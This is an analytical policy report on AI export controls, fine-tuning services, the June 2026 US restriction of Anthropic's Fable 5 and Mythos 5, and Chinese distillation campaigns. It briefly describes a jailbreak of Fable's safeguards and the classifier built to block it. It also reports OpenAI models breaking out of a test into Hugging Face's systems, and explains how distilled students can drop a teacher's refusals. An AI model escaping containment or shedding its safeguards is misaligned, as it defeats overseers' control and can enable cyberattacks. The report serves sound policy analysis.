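OpenAI's timetable applies only to its own platform. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes an almost identical request on Microsoft's cloud. Still, the newer services mostly follow Tinker. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers write their own training loop for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and the company promises that they own the result. Baseten offers nearly the same calls as Tinker, with a function for downloading checkpoints.

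The interface isn't tied to any of these companies. Twinkle's *Tinker Client* shows how to send Tinker's calls to a server running different software. A company with suitable chips could therefore offer the same kind of service in another country, and a customer could switch to it without rewriting much code.

### How much capability fine-tuning adds

The best figures for specialised skills come from Tinker's customers. Exa, a search company, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to search the web and combine facts from several sources. Thinking Machines' product page, *Tinker*, reports that on a test of 200 questions, with 200 attempts at each, the model answered 50.0 per cent correctly before this training and 83.9 per cent afterwards. A Qwen model almost sixty times as large, without this training, got 77.4 per cent with the same search tools.

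The gain of 34 points is too large to be luck. The lead over the bigger model is less certain, because 200 questions are a small sample however often each model attempts them. The lead is also on only one kind of task, and nothing in the result suggests that the small model would beat the large one at writing software or translating a contract.

Mercor, which builds training tasks for AI companies, trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 1,240 tasks from investment banking, law and consulting. The tasks included realistic files to work on and scoring rules written by experts. After 60 steps of reinforcement learning, the model completed 110 of 480 new tasks on its first attempt, up from 55, but still failed more than three-quarters of them.

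Both results probably overstate the benefits of fine-tuning. Thinking Machines chose them to advertise Tinker, so unsuccessful projects are missing, and Mercor sells the sort of training tasks whose value it was measuring. Still, the results show that a modest amount of well-chosen material can make a model much more useful for a particular job. A military analyst or a weapons designer could benefit as much as a bank, given the right examples and a reliable way to score answers.

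Direct measurements of dangerous capability are rarer. OpenAI made one in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b, a model that Tinker now offers. Before the release, its researchers tried to maximize the model's dangerous capabilities in two fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. They then compared the trained versions with other open models and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

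The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It seemed to add slightly to what other open models could already do in biology, but did not advance the frontier much. This is fairly strong evidence about that model, since OpenAI's researchers had better tools and more experience than most people who might misuse it. It suggests that fine-tuning could not make up for a weaker base model, at least with the methods of the time.

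The finding is now dated, though. OpenAI is retiring o3 on 11 December 2026, and Tinker's customers can now start from much stronger models than gpt-oss-120b. If fine-tuning adds a limited amount to the base model's abilities, the choice of base model matters more than the training, and the 2025 test is weak evidence of what a fine-tuned Kimi-K3.1-Pro could do.

Kim's point that an unskilled user gains little from compute also needs some updating, because AI models can now do part of the engineering. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training plans and corrected its mistakes while fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. Thinking Machines says prediction error on new data fell by about 15 per cent. The gain was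 modest, the fine-tuned model was very small and the company picked the example, but a user without an engineer could plausibly get a similar result.

### Which services give substantive access to training

Tinker sells fine-tuning through an API. The customer chooses the data, the loss function and the number of steps, can repeat the process as often as it likes, and keeps the resulting weights. Together AI and Baseten seem to offer much the same. None of these services gives customers access to the large training runs that produce a new frontier model, and preventing that access is the main aim of US chip controls.

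OpenAI's service is harder to classify. Its customers can change what a model does for their own purposes, which is the practical point of training, but they choose from a short list of models and methods and can't download the tuned model. They have substantive access to that model for as long as OpenAI allows it, but little access to training itself, and from January most will have no access to training.

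A threshold based on chips misses all of these services at ordinary scale. By the usual rule of thumb, the turbine job on Kimi-K3.1-Pro takes at most:

6 × 104 billion × 15 million ≈ 9.4 × 10^18 operations

The fine-tuning job takes roughly 10^19 operations, which would take a B200 less than three hours at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. Storing the model's weights at one byte each requires about fifteen B200s, but the limit in the November rule is about 333. The job is also roughly a ten-millionth of the 10^26 operations in South Korea's AI law. Both thresholds count only the computation used for fine-tuning, not the much larger amount used to train the base model.

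The job would fall outside the rule even without the API, because the rule also would not cover the turbine company renting fifteen or twenty B200s, logging in through SSH and doing the same fine-tuning. Because the base models are public, the company could even use chips in its own country if it had enough of them. Refusing a Chinese customer access to Tinker would be inconvenient for that customer and require some extra engineering time, but it would rarely prevent small training jobs.

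An API makes more difference for a customer that wants to train on a very large scale, such as with months of reinforcement learning. Such a customer might well use more than 333 B200s' worth of computing power, but it would be hard to tell when. Thinking Machines spreads work over shared pools of chips, so one customer's batch might occupy hundreds of chips for a second and none for the next minute. The November rule measures capacity at one moment, which suits a lease but hardly suits this kind of shared use.

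A customer's spending is a rough proxy for its compute use. At the $3.10 per chip-hour implied by Datasection's contract, 333 B200s cost about $25,000 a day. A provider that doesn't sell below that cost can assume that a customer paying less than $25,000 a day is, on average, under the limit. Nearly every fine-tuning customer would spend far less than that, and the provider could look more closely at the few that didn't.

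It is unclear whether BIS would count training calls. The argument for counting them is stronger than for questions to a finished model, because the customer decides what the chips compute and the provider's work is plainly "for" that customer. Even if BIS did count them, section 744.24 doesn't seem to reach a provider whose chips are in the United States. IAPS's proposed amendment to the Senate bill would address the uncertainty about whether training calls count by naming fine-tuning explicitly.

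A rule for small jobs would have to be based on something other than computing power, such as the customer's identity or the subject of the training data. Training APIs are better suited to such a rule than rented servers because the training examples pass through the provider's systems. Thinking Machines promises never to train its own models on customers' content, but this still allows it to check the content for signs of weapons work. Customers with trade secrets in their data would object to extensive checks, and stricter checks would give anyone with something to hide more reason to use a small private cluster.

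## The June 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by the nationality of their users. Most of those users could only send the models requests and read the answers.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of it.

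### From shutdown to return

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company now needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. An engineer in California on a work visa therefore counted, even one employed by Anthropic.

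The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 again, as reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

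Anthropic said the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that one customer, the litigation-software company Legion, sued the government on 23 June. Legion had employees in Canada, and argued among other things that the order exceeded the government's powers. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on that argument.

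### The reasons for the order

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details. The company believed the jailbreak had actually prompted the letter, and said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

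The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

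Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the tests covered only the reported technique. But if the result is right, Chinese intelligence could get most of the same help from a Chinese model even with foreign access to Fable blocked. The case for restricting Mythos was stronger. Anthropic says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Semafor also reports that US officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That concern fits the military-intelligence ground much better than the jailbreak does, although Anthropic could have addressed it by removing particular partners.

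### The terms of Fable's return

Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols for the models, according to the Reuters text in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Those terms are vague, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

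Anthropic's most concrete change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 model answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, so Fable was slightly less useful when users regained access.

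Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for joint research. These promises do not appear to be conditions of a licence, since Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement entirely. But the government could presumably send another letter if it thought the company had broken them.

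### Is-informed letters

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, even if the item is not on any published control list. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) cites letters that BIS sent to chip companies in 2022, shortly before publishing its first broad controls on chip sales to China.

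Because the November 2026 rule on chips is published, any data-centre operator can read it, work out whether a customer exceeds the limit and submit objections. The rule also gave existing services time to apply for a licence. The June letter gave Anthropic no such period, and its competitors could not tell from the letter what would make their own models subject to the same treatment.

A letter also needs approval from fewer officials. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic did not go through interagency review, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said letters do not require their formal approval.

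Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Four members of the U.S. House (2026), two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler's testimony suggests the department skipped at least the interagency part.

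### What Anthropic exported

Exporting normally means sending an item abroad or revealing technology, but when someone in Toronto asks Fable a question, the model stays on a server and the person receives only an answer. Four plausible accounts of what Anthropic exported lead to quite different controls.

| What Anthropic exported | Whose access a control would restrict | Fit with earlier export law | Support in the letter and official actions |
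|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle the weights, and foreign sites that store them | Good | The letter refers to sending "the model" abroad |
| Technology contained in answers | Foreign users, but only for certain answers | Plausible | No wording in the letter, but the remedy was a filter |
| A computing service | Usually nobody | Poor | None |
| Use of the model's functions | Every foreign user | Poor | Officials decided which organisations could have access |

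The weights fit export controls most easily. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sending them to a foreign data centre would be an ordinary export, and showing them to a foreign employee in California could be a deemed export. But a control on weights alone would have left the user in Toronto free to keep asking the model questions. It would mostly have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards.

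The letter did not specify which part of the model it controlled. Its definition of an export sounds like a control on weights, since according to IAPS it covers any "sending or taking of the model" out of the country, but the letter also covered release to foreign nationals. Commerce's old control category for weights did not clarify the letter's scope, because the department was not enforcing it.

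An individual answer could also contain controlled technology, just as the result of a missile calculation can. Rozenshtein argues that the legal definition of technology could cover code that helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The user receives the answer, so any technology in it has clearly been released. But most answers contain no controlled technology, so on this theory Commerce could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, in case Anthropic's filters let a dangerous answer through.

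Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two objections to the theory that the model's answers were the export. The letter did not mention individual answers or specify the controlled items they might help someone make or use. It also applied before anyone had asked a question, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release. However, the theory explains better than the others why officials lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its filter, even though the weights were just as valuable as before and foreign users could again query the model.

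Anthropic is more naturally described as providing a service, but BIS's opinions from 2009 onwards explain that services generally fall outside the export regulations. The Treasury can restrict some services through sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services. Lutnick did not invoke those powers. Using them would have created another problem, because the sanctions statute bars restrictions on "informational materials", and Legion argued in its lawsuit that Fable's answers were such materials.

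The remaining possibility is that use of the function itself counts as the export. Anthropic would then export Mythos whenever it let a foreign person use the model to look for software flaws, even if the person learned nothing about how it works. Officials appear to have applied the letter this way. In the 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick waived the licence for organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees". Anthropic then began restoring their access to the hosted model. These organisations would hardly have needed a waiver if the original letter covered only the weights. There is also no public sign that officials told Anthropic, in more than two weeks of talks, that it had misread the order and could have kept answering foreign users.

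The legal basis for treating use as export is weak. BIS explained in 2016 that even seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, because it may not reveal the technology inside. Commerce could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting enough answers. *Harvard Law Review* responds by comparing models to object code, which is source code translated into a form a computer can run. An expert can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of slowly copying a model should be a stronger reason to treat its use as an export.

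However, Anthropic would not have won every point easily. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that the company might have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software, but that is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument that users never receive the model.

No official has published a legal explanation that settles the matter. Lutnick's withdrawal on 30 June again referred to exports and deemed exports "of the Mythos or Fable models", without explaining how a hosted model is exported. BIS's November rule reached remote users by requiring licences for chips, which suggests that the agency was not confident it could already require licences for remote access.

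### Aiming a control by nationality

The letter worked within hours, because Anthropic did not have to find or recover anything. It only had to stop answering.

Limiting the shutdown to foreigners was much harder. A network address may show roughly where a user is, but it can't distinguish a Canadian in Boston from an American there. Payment details do not establish citizenship either. A provider could demand passports, as OpenAI once asked a customer of its reinforcement fine-tuning service for identity documents, but Anthropic could not have checked hundreds of millions of people on a Friday evening. Checking the account holder would not be enough for a business account. Legion built its product on Anthropic's models, so Anthropic would also have needed to know who was using Legion's product, and that person might change from one request to the next.

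The partial return on 26 June avoided most of this work by approving organisations. A hospital on the list, for example, would not have had to separate its foreign engineers from its American ones. This approach is easier to run and probably safer, since an organisation can be responsible for its staff's conduct. But it leaves out anyone outside an approved organisation, including American citizens whom the original order was never meant to restrict.

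### Allies that depend on American models

The order made no exception for allied governments. Axios reports that the shutdown stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies. Those capabilities depended on Anthropic, which could provide them only while the US government allowed it. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence. It describes the danger as growing rather than immediate, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems. Training a rival model is unrealistic for most countries because the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power, and the cost of leading models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. The paper instead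 recommends guaranteed access by agreement, shared regional capacity, and enough domestic computing power to run models whose weights anyone can download.

Such models are a partial substitute. In July, British and American government researchers tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models completed it in six or seven. The researchers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the difference may be smaller for a defender using the ordinary versions. When OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing,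 according to five members of the U.S. Senate (2026).

The senators feared that sudden shutdowns would push more users towards Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the order, though that is weak evidence of lasting change. If they are right, the order could weaken the control it relied on, because allies could replace Fable, which Washington can cut off, with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 that runs on their own machines and that nobody can cut off.

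### The dispute over the order

The best argument for the order is that officials may have had to act before they knew how bad the jailbreak was. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice, which stops a possible leak first and leaves the technical dispute for later. An outage does users some harm but can end within days, while anyone who has received working attack code can keep it. The department's spokesman also pointed to how quickly the department had resolved its concerns.

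This is a good reason for a government to have an emergency power. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in statute. The same reason is a weaker defence of this order. Officials never published evidence that Fable's jailbreak gave users anything that other models did not, and they used a legal power aimed at foreign military intelligence to deal with what seems to have been mainly a safeguard problem. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and would have lost access only because Anthropic could not carry out the order as written.

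Critics also suspected favouritism. The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic since earlier in the year, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. That does not prove it was retaliation, and Kessler said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. But outsiders cannot check the government's reasons, because the letter was private and had no published criteria. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, including people at firms that had no obvious reason to help Anthropic.

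### Agreements since June

No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public. That is only modest evidence that none exists, because the government does not publish these letters and recipients can choose not to disclose them.

Agreements have followed instead. On 26 June, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration approved a wider release in early July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order to Anthropic served as an implicit threat, which made such requests voluntary in name only. Kessler more or less confirmed the threat when he was asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for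 restricting a model's spread, and that companies now knew this.

The formal basis for this cooperation is an executive order of 2 June. It lets developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and expressly states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers invited to take part may know its terms, but a foreign company deciding whether to build on an American model cannot find out what might end its access.

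## Copying a model's abilities by querying it many times

The Commerce Department could have defended its letter to Anthropic by arguing that users can copy some of a model's abilities if they collect enough of its answers. Anthropic had already complained about such copying. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers of querying Claude on an industrial scale, and two days before the department's June letter it wrote to the Senate about a fourth.

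Distillation is a technique in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor follows the same steps when it distils another company's model without permission.

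### From saved answers to a second model

Suppose a developer's model is poor at fixing bugs, and the developer wants it to do as well as Claude. The developer gathers prompts, perhaps 500,000 bug reports with the relevant code. A short program sends each prompt to Claude's API and saves the answer. The developer runs the repaired code and keeps only the answers that work. It then trains its own model, the "student", to predict those answers from Claude, the "teacher", one token at a time. This is ordinary fine-tuning, so the developer can use its own chips, rented chips or a training API. If it works, the student also gets better at fixing bugs that were not among the prompts.

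Anthropic sends the developer no weights, source code or technical documents, only the kind of answers it sells to other customers.

In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described a stricter form of distillation, in which the student learns the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't expose enough information for this. A student model copying Claude therefore has to learn from text alone.

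*Inherited or Learned?* (2026) tested how strongly student models picked up a behaviour implanted in their teachers. Students that saw only the teacher's text showed 77 per cent of the effect of full distillation in a set-up with Qwen models and 49 per cent in one with Llama models. This suggests that students can learn a good deal from text alone, although an implanted quirk is different from skill at programming.

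The text is more useful if it includes the teacher's reasoning. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a student model can learn the method by imitating that reasoning. Providers usually hide or summarise it, partly to prevent copying.

A developer can also use the teacher without training the student to imitate its answers. The developer can ask Claude to grade the student's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning, or ask Claude to write new problems with tests that check the solutions.

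### Which abilities transfer

The student model improves mostly at the tasks the prompts cover, so the choice of prompts matters as much as their number. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes the number of calls a developer can make from the number of distinct prompts it has. A developer with 1,000 prompts can send each one a hundred times and collect 100,000 answers. The repeated calls help the developer find the best answer to each problem, but the student is still trained on only 1,000 problems.

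Good prompts are harder to get than answers. In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts and says that finding them is often the hardest part. Requests from real customers are therefore valuable even before a stronger model has answered them.

Form tends to transfer more easily than judgement. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained a very small model to summarise text and measured how much of its distance from the teacher it made up:

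share of gap closed = (student after training − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

The student closed 92 per cent of the gap on the length of its summaries but only 12 per cent on their faithfulness to the source. A larger student would probably do better, and summarising is a narrow task. Still, anyone who judged this student by how its summaries looked would overrate it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, gave a similar warning in an April 2026 memo. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he wrote that distilled products could appear to match American models on selected benchmarks.

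*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students of a much stronger teacher generally did better than students of a weaker one, even when the students were small. On some tasks, though, at least one student did worse after distillation than before it.

The student model may not inherit any of the teacher's safeguards, because the developer can leave refusals out of the training set. Anthropic says that in its research, distilled models became more capable in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student learns to reason better in general, but Anthropic has not published the figures.

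### The querying campaigns reported in 2026

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax nevertheless had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

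OpenAI had complained to Congress eleven days earlier. Its memo to the House committee on China accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the same committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

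Anthropic sent a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, where the Remote Access Security Act was pending. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) dates the letter to 10 June. In it, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, who used about 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make, so a provider has to add up use across accounts to detect a campaign.

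In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported still higher totals. In the table, "agentic" tasks are ones where a model takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
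| Moonshot | February | Not given | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | over 151 million | Written-out reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | over 23 million | Written-out reasoning |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Written-out reasoning |
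| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Written-out reasoning, cleaning and grading data |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Coding sessions for further training |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba's 151 million overlap with the 28.8 million in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice.

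Some of the prompts came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Anthropic says Moonshot sent it nearly 300,000 customer requests in ten days, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. DeepSeek reportedly did something similar. Moonshot could save these exchanges to collect realistic prompts with a stronger model's answers. Moonshot's customers unknowingly sent private data to Anthropic, including surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military.

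The exchange counts are probably the most reliable part of these reports, because Anthropic keeps its own records. It is harder to establish which company was behind an account. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter chip controls.

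The broadest accusation comes from a US government advisory. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes distillation as the core of AI development at six Chinese firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). Its details are less convincing because some of the dates conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or mixed up several campaigns.

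The advisory also says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had little time to use Fable's answers. Fable was public for only three days before the June shutdown, and government researchers were testing Kimi K3 in July, the month Fable returned. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

### What the accused companies and China have said

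The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, before the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too, in its September report.

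China's Ministry of Commerce answered the US advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right about the technique, but Anthropic's complaint also concerns fraudulent accounts and the use of its models' answers without permission.

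### Thirteen million exchanges in tokens and dollars

MiniMax's reported total allows a rough estimate of what a campaign costs and yields. In his February article, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic didn't say how many tokens were input, such as program files, and how many were Claude's output, which costs more. The estimates below use Claude Opus 4.6's list price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

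| Tokens per exchange | Share that is output | Total tokens | Output tokens | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | One-fifth | 130 billion | 26 billion | $1.2 million |
| 25,000 | One-fifth | 325 billion | 65 billion | $2.9 million |
| 25,000 | All | 325 billion | 325 billion | $8.1 million |

MiniMax may have paid much less. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that Chinese users can buy resold access to Claude at 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. At those discounts, the lowest estimate would fall to between $120,000 and $350,000. The cost would also be lower if the exchanges were short. The security study *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) priced 4,000 queries to Opus 4.6 at $53.68, or about 1.3 cents each. Thirteen million queries at that rate would cost about $174,000, but the study's queries were probably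 much shorter than a coding task.

For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped to build, had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be reasonable. Even the table's lowest estimate of output tokens is larger than Olmo 3's set, so MiniMax could have discarded some answers and still had enough for a substantial round of fine-tuning.

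The number of exchanges overstates the number of separate training examples, though. An agentic coding task may take thirty requests, each repeating much of the previous one. If all of MiniMax's exchanges were like this, it would have collected about 430,000 tasks, fewer than the million prompts in a typical set. Some exchanges also produce no new examples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean material it had already collected.

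Training the student on the answers takes little computing power. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that kind once on all 130 billion tokens takes:

6 × 32 billion × 130 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 operations

This is less than 1 per cent of Kimi K2's original training. It would take about a day on 333 B200s, roughly the limit in the November rule, so the rule does little to prevent this step. The copier still needs a good model to start from, and training one takes far more chips.

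### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Distillation can close most of the gap on a particular skill under good conditions. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The student then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The same Qwen model reached only 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

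That result is close to a best case for distillation. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which outsiders can't normally get from Claude, and a program can check the answers to mathematics problems. The test also had only 30 problems.

Sceptics mainly argue that distillation only gives a model its start. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says the largest improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. At that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, and Claude's answers can't replace them. The developer still has to do the hard parts itself, which are building varied tasks, checking solutions reliably and stopping the model from cheating.

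DeepSeek's research supports the argument. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first training on worked examples, and scored 71.0 per cent on AIME. Its underlying model had probably seen some AI-written text from the web, but that differs from training on a planned collection of a teacher model's answers. The Zyphra post also notes that American companies pay human experts to write out solutions. Chinese companies could do the same in China at greater expense. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers without a large company's data.

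Lambert is a little less dismissive and thinks distillation is most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as a type of physics problem where American models are far ahead. The developer can get a starting set of training data from the best model and focus on the work that follows. But the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and he expects the benefit to shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training.

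Some of this scepticism is out of date. In February, Lambert reasonably judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. By July, Anthropic was attributing eighty times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks. Also according to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement-learning environments and Zhipu used it to write tasks and tests, which is work that sceptics say developers must do themselves. None of this work would appear as copied text in the finished model, but cutting off access to Claude would still slow it.

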